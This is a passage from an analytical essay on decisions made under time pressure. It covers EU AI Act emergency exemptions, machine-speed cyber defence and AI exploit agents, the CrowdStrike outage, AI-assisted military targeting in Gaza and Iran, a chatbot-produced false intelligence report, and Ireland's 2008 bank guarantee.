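Article 46 of the AI Act applies the same idea to the software itself. Systems that the act classes as high-risk normally have to pass an assessment before anyone uses them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46*, police and civil protection agencies may put a specific system into service in an emergency without waiting for permission to skip the assessment. They can ask for permission during or after use, according to the software company Securiti. The European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies the exception on the grounds that getting new technology quickly may be crucial for health and safety.

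This route is looser than the one for facial recognition. The agency must submit its request without undue delay, but there is no 24-hour limit. The authority that supervises products on the market reviews the request, rather than a judge. If the authority refuses, the agency must stop using the system and discard the results.

Suppose an earthquake hits a city and the civil protection agency uses an unassessed system to rank emergency calls. Two days later the authority refuses permission because the system ranks calls from people with strong accents as less urgent. The agency can discard the rankings, but some ambulances have already gone to the wrong streets. The threshold for acting before review also helps little with an untested system, because nobody knows how often its recommendations are right.

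The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act in July 2026 but left both emergency routes as they were. It adds bans on systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images without consent. It also postpones the main duties for many high-risk systems, including facial recognition, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 46 will have little to exempt such systems from. But Article 5 has applied since February 2025, so police in a country with the necessary law can search live crowds before the act's accuracy standards for the software take effect.

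The case for skipping an assessment is also weaker than that for skipping a judge's approval, because an agency in an earthquake zone can have its software assessed before an earthquake happens. Police cannot ask a judge to approve a search for an abducted girl until she has been abducted.

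## Cyber defence at machine speed

People who defend computer networks often have even less time than police looking for an abducted child. One criminal group may break into a network and pass the access to a second group, which steals data or locks files for ransom. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. An analyst who needs ten minutes to check an alert can't keep up, so defenders have a strong reason to let software act first.

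### How quickly attackers exploit a new flaw

Many break-ins start with a flaw in software. Once the maker publishes a patch, defenders need to install it before attackers first use the flaw. Several research groups measure how much time this leaves, and their results differ widely.

The best-known count is the Zero Day Clock, which Tom's Hardware credits to Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, it compares the date a US database published each flaw with the earliest sign of an attack in public catalogues. One of those catalogues belongs to the company VulnCheck, whose own figures appear in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Google's researchers keep a third count, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the results since 2018.

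| Count | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Median for flaws published in a given year | 771 days (2018) | 0 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Median for flaws added to its catalogue in a given period | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Google | Mean time to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |

A negative figure means that attacks begin, on average, before a patch is available.

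The first two counts share much of their data but group it differently. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers started exploiting only recently. The Clock groups flaws by year of publication, so its figures for recent years leave out attacks that are still to come. When the Clock's figures were last audited, on 11 May 2026, the longest possible delay for a flaw published on 1 January that year was 130 days.

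The Clock's early figures probably err in the other direction. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, opened its catalogue in November 2021, and the Clock uses the date CISA listed a flaw as a sign of attack. A flaw that attackers used immediately in early 2018 could therefore seem to have gone unused for almost four years, unless another catalogue had an earlier date. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) raises similar doubts and notes that the Clock counts 320 flaws attacked before disclosure in 2024, while a competing database, which the blog's author works on, has 89.

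The Clock's most dramatic numbers, a mean of one hour later in 2026 and one minute by 2028, are projections from an exponential curve fitted to the yearly figures. In May, the measured mean for 2026 was 2.4 days, based on only 44 flaws. StackHawk (2026), a security company, later reported that the mean had fallen below zero, which an exponential curve of this kind cannot do.

All three counts show attackers getting faster, but this does not mean every flaw is now urgent. Garrity found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in earlier periods. VulnCheck added only 14 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones for every 1,000 published.

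AI is partly responsible for the recent acceleration. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version, and *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a system built to work backwards from patches. The system could attack without human input, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Attackers may not even need a patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents used a rough idea of what a flaw concerned to find it before the fix was public.

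In late August 2026 someone used AI agents to attack PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article on an investment firm's blog, reports that the agents built attacks on two flaws disclosed four days earlier and made their first break-in within four hours of starting. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, according to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*.

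But Ezra and Zhang point out that professional attackers were already exploiting flaws before patches came out, even before such agents existed. Kutscher also does not think AI directly caused breaches in 2025. Faster patching cannot stop an attack that comes before the patch, so defenders also need other quick measures.

### What defenders can undo

Defenders can respond in several ways, and the time they have depends on the response as well as on the attacker.

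| Action | How fast it must be | How to undo it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Seconds to minutes | Reconnect it | Anyone who depends on the machine |
| Block traffic | Seconds to minutes | Lift the block or let it expire | Innocent users of the same address |
| Install a patch | Hours to days | Restore the old version, if the machine still starts | Everyone who uses the software |
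| Shut down a service | Minutes to hours | Restart it and check the data | All its users and their customers |
| Strike back | Seldom urgent for defence | Often impossible | Owners of hijacked machines, other governments |

Isolating a machine cuts it off from the network so that an intruder cannot spread. In an invented example, a ten-minute review catches every false alarm but gives a real intruder time to do $50,000 of damage. Isolating an office laptop by mistake costs $100 in lost work. By the formula for acting before review, software should isolate the laptop if the chance of an intruder is above 0.2 percent. If the machine runs a hospital laboratory and a needless interruption costs $20,000, the threshold rises to 29 percent. Staff can reconnect either machine with one click, but by then a doctor waiting for a blood result may have had to treat the patient without it.

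Traffic blocks are easier to limit because they can expire automatically. If the software mistakes a busy office for an attacker, a 15-minute block ends even if nobody notices the error. But attackers can exploit automatic blocking by forging the source address of their traffic. A tax agency that blocks every suspicious address could be tricked into cutting off its own bank. The agency should therefore keep a list of connections that software may not block without human approval.

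Patching usually leaves more time. In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and let them defer less dangerous ones. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, lists the four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Tenable, a security company, describes a 16-tier table with a three-day deadline for the worst flaws. Agencies must also check systems with those flaws for signs of a break-in, because a patch does not remove an intruder already inside.

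These criteria measure urgency and the harm from a missed threat, but not the harm a faulty patch could do. Three days leaves time to test a patch on a few machines first, but may be too long for some flaws. StackHawk cites a Google analysis which found that, of the flaws first exploited after disclosure, 12 percent were attacked within a day of the patch and 29 percent within a week. An agency that cannot patch safely in a day can block access to the vulnerable service in the meantime.

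Shutting down a whole service protects it but also causes some of the disruption that an attack would. In May 2021 ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company stopped the pipeline as a precaution and began to restart it five days later. The valves were easy to reopen, but by then drivers had reacted to the shutdown by emptying many filling stations.

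Striking back is the hardest action to undo and the easiest to postpone. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so deleting files on the machine that sent the attack may destroy the records of a university that had no part in it. Malicious software can also spread beyond its target. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage around the world. Retaliation can wait because a defender can usually stop an attack by disconnecting its own machines, then take days to find out who was responsible.

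### Review that cannot verify

In May 2026, The Cipher Brief, a national security website, published an opinion essay that presents the argument for acting without human approval. It argues that the state loses most of the speed if the person approving an AI recommendation repeats the software's work, and that checking only whether the answer looks plausible still loses some speed and adds little safety. The essay proposes either slowing the system or narrowing its task until review is possible, or admitting that the software decides and designing controls for that.

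The essay's best example, which involves no AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain American government systems. Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes, but the escorts often did not understand the commands they were entering. Adding another escort or a longer pause before each command would have made the work more expensive or slower without adding much protection. The same problem arises when people approve military targets generated by AI, where lives are at stake.

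The essay recommends separating reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones. Patching an isolated system automatically would then need less human review than a lethal strike. The division is sensible, but the essay overstates how much delay human approval causes. It relies on the Clock's projections and says that the mean time to exploitation had already fallen below one day in 2026, although the Clock's own figure in May was 2.4 days. Review is also often a small part of the delay. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts 59 days after Microsoft had released the patch that would have stopped it, and removing a ten-minute approval would not have helped a hospital that had still not installed it.

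The essay also treats review mainly as something a person does. Ghanem's five criteria for how far an action may be automated leave room for automated review. Consequence, reversibility and time correspond to stakes, reversibility and urgency. Exposure to an adversary covers cases such as the forged address. The fifth, verifiability, is whether there is an independent check on what matters. A test program can start a patched computer, open its main applications and report a failure in minutes. It can do this without interpreting the AI's reasoning, and fatigue doesn't affect its checks, however many patches there are.

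Such a test can make fast action safer where human approval would be a formality, but only for the faults it covers. A patched system may start normally and still let every clerk read every tax file. Ghanem's rule for acting under time pressure requires an action to be easy to reverse or easy to verify. It therefore allows actions that are easy to verify but hard to reverse, which is risky when the same action reaches many machines at once, because one gap in the test then affects all of them. The Cipher Brief's distinction between contained and uncontained effects covers this danger better than Ghanem's list, which includes it only as part of consequence.

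### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed that software changes can be hard to reverse. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a small file meant to help its software recognise a new attack technique. The software expected 20 pieces of input, but the file made it look for a 21st. Windows crashed, and on many machines it crashed again at every restart.

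CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. About 97 percent of the affected systems were working again by 25 July, six days after the update, and about 99 percent by 29 July.

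Recovery took so long because the update had disabled the machines that needed the correction. Some recovered after repeated restarts, but staff had to start many others in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If a disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing 8.5 million machines by hand would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand working years.

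As with Robodebt's debts, withdrawing the update did not repair its effects, and nobody could restore a missed operation or a lost day's trade.

CrowdStrike also had a fast track and a slow track for updates, and it wrongly put the file on the fast one. Customers could hold back new versions of the main program until others had tried them, but not these smaller files, which the company treated as data about threats and released quickly to everyone. A fault in the automatic checker led it to approve the file. The company had sorted updates by file type, although a data file could stop a computer just as completely as a new program.

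Sending the file to 10,000 machines first would have revealed the fault within minutes and made the outage about 850 times smaller. The other customers would have waited perhaps an hour for protection against one attack technique. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them. A government that lets AI write or install patches also needs to release them in stages, and it needs a way to restore machines that won't start. The first group should include old and unusual computers, because a fault that affects only those would otherwise appear after the patch had gone to everyone.

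### Moving approval downwards for foreign operations

Governments also break into foreign networks to stop attacks before they arrive. Under Barack Obama's 2012 directive, PPD-20, proposals for such operations went through a series of White House committees. An officer on the Joint Staff later said "anyone could stop the process at any point". In 2018 Donald Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which lets the president delegate defined powers over time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace to the defence secretary. The defence department, which receives this authority, also runs the consultation with other agencies.

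Corn, the former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, makes the case for this change in the 2021 article *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology*. Corn argues that failing to decide is a decision, and that the old process let agencies block an operation without answering for the consequences. For example, lawyers argued for years about whether secret military operations online counted as covert action, which by long-standing policy belongs to the CIA. Congress settled the matter in 2018 by classing these operations as traditional military activity, and complained that the government had "squandered years" on such discussions.

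Corn is persuasive about the old delays but less persuasive about how fast the new process needs to be. He contrasts deliberations that took months or years with automated attacks that will unfold in nanoseconds. A defence secretary can't approve an operation that fast either, and many operations leave time for a review lasting a day or a week. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for a Russian company that spread political messages through fake accounts. The election date had been public for years, so officials could have debated the operation well beforehand. The operation was also fairly easy to reverse, because the company could get back online.

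Diplomats object that an operation may pass through countries outside the dispute. When Cyber Command prepared to delete Islamic State propaganda in 2016, it found material on servers in about 35 countries. *The Washington Post* reported that officials from the State Department, the CIA and the FBI wanted to warn allied governments first, while the Pentagon feared that warnings would expose the operation. An ally that discovers American hackers in its networks may stop sharing intelligence, and an apology may not restore that cooperation.

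Intelligence agencies worry instead that an attack can destroy a source. The *Post* also described a website that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to watch extremists. In 2008 the American military dismantled it because commanders believed that fighters were using it to plan attacks in Iraq. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. Someone could have rebuilt the website, but its users would hardly have trusted it again.

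Both disputes came before NSPM-13, but they show what a faster process can overlook. An agency that blocked an operation under the old rules did not have to answer for the attack that followed, while the Pentagon may now decide without bearing most of the diplomatic damage or the loss of a CIA source. A fixed deadline would address both problems better than an unlimited veto or a purely military decision. For instance, the State Department and the CIA could have 24 hours to object in writing, after which the defence secretary would have to decide and answer each objection. The deadline could be longer for operations that might destroy data or spread to other networks.

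The public can't judge whether NSPM-13 already works like this, because the text is classified. Corn cites dozens of operations as a sign that the memorandum made the military more agile, but that count does not show how many were worthwhile. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022. The news site CyberScoop reported that the State Department wanted more say over operations that affect other countries, and that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority. Federal law requires the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees of Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. The committees can question the decision and tighten the rules for later operations, but by then an ally may have found the intruders and a source may have stopped providing intelligence.

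## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces that use AI to find targets can create time pressure for themselves, because the software proposes targets faster than officers can check them. Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced scarcity of time, as opposed to an inherent one, such as that set by the flight time of a missile. Inherent scarcity is imposed from outside the organisation, whereas commanders induce scarcity when they expect their staff to keep up with the software, and they could relieve it by asking for fewer targets or assigning more people.

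Inherent urgency is a reason to accelerate a decision, but a commander who cites induced urgency is arguing in a circle, because acceleration caused that urgency.

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli military reportedly used several decision support systems to choose targets in Gaza. The magazines +972 and Local Call described them in 2023 and 2024, relying largely on anonymous intelligence officers. By their account, Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, Lavender rated how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and Where's Daddy alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his home.

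The figure for target production has the best support. Amoroso and colleagues cite undisclosed sources who said that automation had raised production from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, gave the same numbers publicly that year. He was describing the 11-day war of May 2021 and added that the military had attacked half of the targets.

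The claims about review come only from anonymous officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Another compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Sources also put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent, and the errors included people with a loose connection to militants or none. According to the magazines, the military calculated that rate by checking several hundred names, and commanders then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

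The Israeli military denied this in 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but both could be partly right about review, since officers can spend 20 seconds on a check even if the rules require it to be thorough.

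### What 20 seconds can catch

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 100 in 33 minutes. If Lavender is wrong about ten of them and all ten are men, an officer who checks only the target's sex will approve all ten.

Suppose instead that an analyst spends an hour on each name and catches eight of the ten. The work would take 100 hours, or one day for 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An army at war can easily afford 13 salaries, so if the officers' account is right, their commanders chose the 20-second check and were not forced into it by a shortage of time.

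The example combines figures from different systems. Kochavi's 100 targets a day came from the 2021 war, while the 20 seconds and the 10 percent error rate describe Lavender in the later war. The magazines reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. At that error rate, about 3,700 of them would be mistakes. Being marked did not mean a person had been attacked, so the number of people killed by mistake could be much lower.

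The error rate also leaves out much of the harm, because it measures only whether the marked person belonged to an armed group. Officers told the magazines that they bombed many of these men at home with their families, and that sometimes the man had left before the bomb fell. A more careful identity check would not have shown that he was out.

More time might not help much if the incentives stayed the same. Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who overrules the software risks personal blame if the decision goes badly, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Approving a name on the screen is also easier than investigating it. Commanders who want a real review therefore need to stop counting approvals as output and credit analysts who find good reasons to reject a name.

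Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the duty to take precautions in attack. This is their stronger argument, because the law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and an hour's work by an analyst looks feasible. They also argue that with a 10 percent error rate, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of hitting people it may not lawfully target, but any large bombing campaign is virtually certain to include some errors. Both arguments depend on the officers' figures, and the paper treats the error rate as known even though the military disputes the whole account.

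### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite, drone, radar and other intelligence to identify possible targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

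Striking a thousand targets a day means hitting one every 86 seconds on average, but each review can take longer because many teams can work in parallel and planners can check targets weeks before a war. "Supported" is also vague, since it can mean that software found a target or only displayed it on a map. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike.

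On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. The American military has not formally accepted responsibility or released its investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

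News reports give a partial account of the events leading to the strike. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility after it had become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators found a missed note in which an intelligence analyst had identified the school, and that computer systems did not share information. If that is right, an analyst had caught the error before the strike, but the people who could have stopped it missed the note.

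Whether AI contributed is less clear. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials named overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline is much stronger than what the officials said. An out-of-date database entry is an ordinary clerical error, and a human planner could have trusted it too. AI may have made people less likely to question the entry, but nobody has published what Maven showed them or how long they looked at it.

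Some of the review was missing because of policy decisions rather than software. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The administration also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. Officials made both choices in peacetime, months before the war with Iran.

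On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI leaves less time to intervene, even where people still launch the weapons. Minab supports the concern about human approval, since commanders approved the strikes and the school was still hit. It gives less support to the concern about time, because the school was a fixed target and there had been time to check it.

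Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, gave O'Connor an explanation that fits better. He said that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had checked, and that AI can speed up this kind of error when it copies existing tasks. The American officers who followed a white Toyota through Kabul for eight hours in 2021 made such an assumption without using AI.

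The military has since changed Maven so that it can reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, although it cannot correct the official databases. Staff must also update their information on planned targets more thoroughly. Checking targets is a good use of fast software, because a mistaken doubt about a building takes up only an hour of an analyst's time. The military could also let Maven suspend a strike on a fixed target by itself but require a person to resume it, just as triage software can be allowed to move patients up the queue but not down.

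### A false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported on 18 September that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. Their CNN story relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The following account draws on Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

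1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, the list of what it carried.
2. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified intercepts, and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
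4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding.

Public reporting traces this error to AI more directly than any of the other errors in Gaza and Iran. The sources say that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, whereas at Minab the false information was already in a database. But the sources are anonymous, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and what made the officials look again.

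The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are used to trusting reports in that format because an analyst has normally weighed the sources before writing one. Apparently nobody had done so here, but the format still made the report seem credible. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*) that bad analysts always failed to question their data, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from.

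Officials still had time to review the report because the steps already taken were reversible. Aircraft can turn back, as White's bombers could, but troops cannot undo a confrontation once they have boarded a Chinese ship. It is therefore sensible to prepare while the evidence is being checked, provided that someone finishes the check before the boarding. The military would be safer with a fixed rule that a second analyst must read the original manifest before anyone boards. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying what AI produces.

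### The case for speed

Some targets disappear quickly. The crew of a mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and if an officer waits for a full review, the crew may fire at an American base the next day. Waiting can also endanger the attackers, since a pilot circling over a target burns fuel and stays within reach of air defences.

Supporters also argue that AI gives officers more information for each decision. In March, Cooper said that AI tools helped commanders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. An officer who once had to request a drone image, an intercepted call and a map of protected sites from separate offices can now see them together. Officials also say the United States must not fall behind China or another rival, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*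 (2026).

Striking before review is easier to justify for a launcher than for a building. Suppose a mistaken strike on a lorry would kill three people, while letting a real launcher escape would lead to two deaths on average. If a review would catch every error, an officer who counts every death equally should strike at once only when the target is more than 60 percent likely to be a launcher. For a building where a mistake would kill 100 people and an hour's delay would lead to 0.1 deaths on average, the threshold is 99.9 percent.

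Whether more information leads to better decisions depends on how commanders use the time they save. Suppose a team has 100 working hours a day, and each target takes five hours of data gathering and one hour of judgement. The team can handle about 16 targets a day. If software cuts the gathering to ten minutes, the team can handle 85 and still spend an hour judging each one. If the commander asks for 300, only ten minutes of judgement remain for each. The software allows a fivefold increase without any loss of care, so the urgency comes from the further increase to 300.

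The evidence so far does not show that this kind of software protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the early use of Maven in Somalia for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced the software, with no evidence that it reduced harm. This does not prove that Maven caused the rise, and AI has improved greatly since then, but those who say that it makes strikes more accurate should be able to show fewer civilian deaths.

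### Options that never reach the commander

Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, published the essay *The Triage Trap* in January, before the war. He accepts much of the case for speed, agreeing that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles and drone swarms. He is concerned about deliberate strikes, where software can remove options before a commander knows they existed.

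Talbert distinguishes what he calls the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software shows only one of the possible targets. Telling the commander to be more sceptical does not help, because there is nothing on the screen to compare the target with.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which his team, playing the enemy, used AI to watch a hotel's cameras for an opposing player. The player left by a side door, head lowered and in a simple disguise. The software gave that camera's footage a low priority and showed the analysts better matches from elsewhere. An analyst later rewound the recording and recognised the player by an uneven walk. An adversary can exploit the ranking in this way, though one exercise is not enough to tell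 how common such failures are. He also describes Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from the real weapons.

To counter the trap, he wants military doctrine to require software to show competing explanations and alternative targets, even if this takes longer. He also proposes that:

- where staffing allows, the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike;
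- analysts should record their own judgement before they see the software's confidence score;
- questioning a target should be as easy as approving it;
- the person who authorises a strike should first explain in one sentence why the target qualifies.

Requiring reports to include competing explanations might have stopped the one about the Chinese ship, since the analyst would have had to consider what else the manifest could mean. Requiring a one-sentence explanation would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because an officer could have written "Revolutionary Guard facility" in good faith, and a second officer who consulted the same database would have agreed. Separating the two jobs helps only if the second person looks at different evidence, such as a recent photograph.

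Talbert admits that his safeguards take time and people, and that units under pressure will bypass them. He therefore wants to use them only for irreversible decisions. But every strike that kills is irreversible, including one on a launcher that is about to move, so commanders also need a way to tell which targets allow time for the safeguards.

### A test for induced urgency

One way to separate the two kinds of urgency is to ask whether the window would still be short if the organisation worked more slowly. An officer can list everything that could close the window, then cross out whatever the organisation controls, such as quotas, flight schedules, staffing and the number of other targets waiting. The inherent window is the time allowed by the factors that remain.

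| Target | What would still close the window | Time left at a slower tempo |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in flight | It lands | Seconds or minutes |
| Missile launcher in the open | The crew drives away | Minutes |
| Commander at a meeting | The meeting ends | Perhaps an hour or two |
| Suspected militant who sleeps at home | He leaves in the morning | Hours, and often again the next night |
| Cargo ship at sea | It reaches port | Hours or days |
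| Building | Its users move out | Days to years |

The plan to board the Chinese ship probably fails the urgency test. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, and a navy can follow it the whole way. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not report the ship's destination. It may have been close to port, but even a few hours would have been enough for a second analyst to read the manifest.

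The suspected militant is harder to classify. If he goes home most nights, an analyst can spend a day on his file and officers will still be able to find him. But during a ground war, he may kill soldiers in the meantime. Officers have to weigh that risk against the lives of everyone else in his building. The risk is a reason to review the most dangerous men first, but it doesn't justify spending only 20 seconds on each man.

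The test needs more care on the first day of a war, because the opening strikes warn the enemy. Once bombs fall on one base, crews at the others will move their launchers and aircraft, so an attacker has good reason to hit many sites at once. This doesn't justify a rushed review beforehand, since the United States and Israel chose when to start. If 1,000 fixed targets each need an hour's check against recent images, 25 analysts can finish in five eight-hour days. Planners need enough analysts to do this shortly before the strikes, when the images are current, rather than rely on an approval from years before.

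In July, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Cooper told the White House and military leaders that the designated targets in Iran were "mostly exhausted". Yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Faster strikes may still have helped by destroying some weapons before Iran could use them. But the military would need to show what it gained by quickly striking buildings that would still have been there a month later.

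A commander could object that slowing down gives the enemy time to speed up. Anyone applying the test should therefore estimate the window for action given the enemy's likely response, which will sometimes shorten it. But a school building stays in place however quickly the enemy makes decisions, and a general worry about falling behind cannot replace an estimate for the specific target.

Officers who want to strike will be tempted to call every target fleeting, much as police can decide for themselves that a search is urgent. The military can check for this afterwards. Before each strike with a shortened review, an officer would record when they expected the opportunity to end and why. Reviewers could then sample these strikes and use later images and intelligence to judge how many targets would still have been there a day later. If most would have been, the unit has been creating its own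 urgency, and its commander should lengthen the reviews or lower the number of targets it has to produce.

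## Decisions by heads of government, from a bank guarantee to the use of force

Political leaders sometimes have to make an irreversible decision by a deadline they cannot move. On the evening of 29 September 2008, Irish ministers had until the markets opened to decide how to keep the country's banks from running out of money. Lenders were pulling money out of the banks, so ministers could not gain time by slowing their own work, as a commander who asks for too many targets can. By morning the government had promised to repay almost everything that six banks owed, and it could not take the promise back.

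### What ministers knew that night

Irish banks had lent heavily to property developers and relied on short-term loans that they had to keep renewing. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, lenders around the world became wary of renewing such loans. Anglo Irish Bank, the country's third largest, was in the most trouble. On Sunday 28 September officials thought it could last the week. On Monday its shares lost almost half their value, and it could not replace the money being withdrawn.

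The Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis pieced the night together in *The Guarantee* from witnesses' memories and a few private notes, because nobody had kept official minutes. Talks in the office of Brian Cowen, the taoiseach (prime minister), began between 18:00 and 19:00. The heads of the two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, joined at about 21:30. Officials telephoned the rest of the cabinet between 01:20 and 01:50. If they called the 13 other ministers one after another, each had on average just over two minutes to consider the largest financial commitment in the state's history. Cowen later said even a cabinet meeting at six in the morning would have been better.

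The central bank and the financial regulator told the meeting that all six banks were solvent, with assets worth more than their debts, and were short only of cash. That advice was based on the banks' own returns and a hurried review by the accountants PwC, which relied on information from the banks' managers. The visiting bankers seem to have been less sure. They asked the government to delete a sentence from its draft announcement that called the banks solvent, and AIB's chairman, Dermot Gleeson, explained years later that "we didn't think some of them were solvent".

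The agency that manages Ireland's national debt had long distrusted Anglo's business model and wanted the state to take the bank over. Two of its officials sat in the next room all evening, but nobody asked them in before the decision. Kevin Cardiff, a senior finance official who agreed with them about Anglo, passed on their view.

### What the guarantee covered

*Misjudging Risk* (2011), the official Nyberg report on the causes of the crisis, puts the guaranteed debts at €375 billion, well over twice the country's annual income.

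| Type of debt | € billion |
|---|---|
| Customers' deposits | 173 |
| Deposits from other banks | 49 |
| Senior unsecured debt, mostly ordinary bonds | 124 |
| Bonds secured on particular assets | 16 |
| Dated subordinated debt, which normally absorbs losses first | 12 |

Earlier that evening the central bank had drafted an announcement of a much smaller guarantee. It would have lasted six months instead of two years and covered only deposits and lending between banks, about €222 billion on these figures. Holders of five-year bonds cannot demand early repayment, so guaranteeing those bonds did little to stop a run. Supporters of the wider guarantee argued that investors needed a simple message, and that many buyers of bank bonds also lent to the Irish state.

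Few people in the building knew how much of their money the banks' creditors could withdraw that week. Bank of Ireland wanted the guarantee to include subordinated debt, but its chief executive, Brian Goggin, told the inquiry that he had not looked at how much his bank owed or when it fell due. Patrick Honohan, the economist who became central bank governor a year after the guarantee, told the inquiry that covering subordinated debt was "clearly a mistake" and that formally covering long-dated bonds was unnecessary (*Patrick Honohan*, 2015).

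### A promise with no legal force

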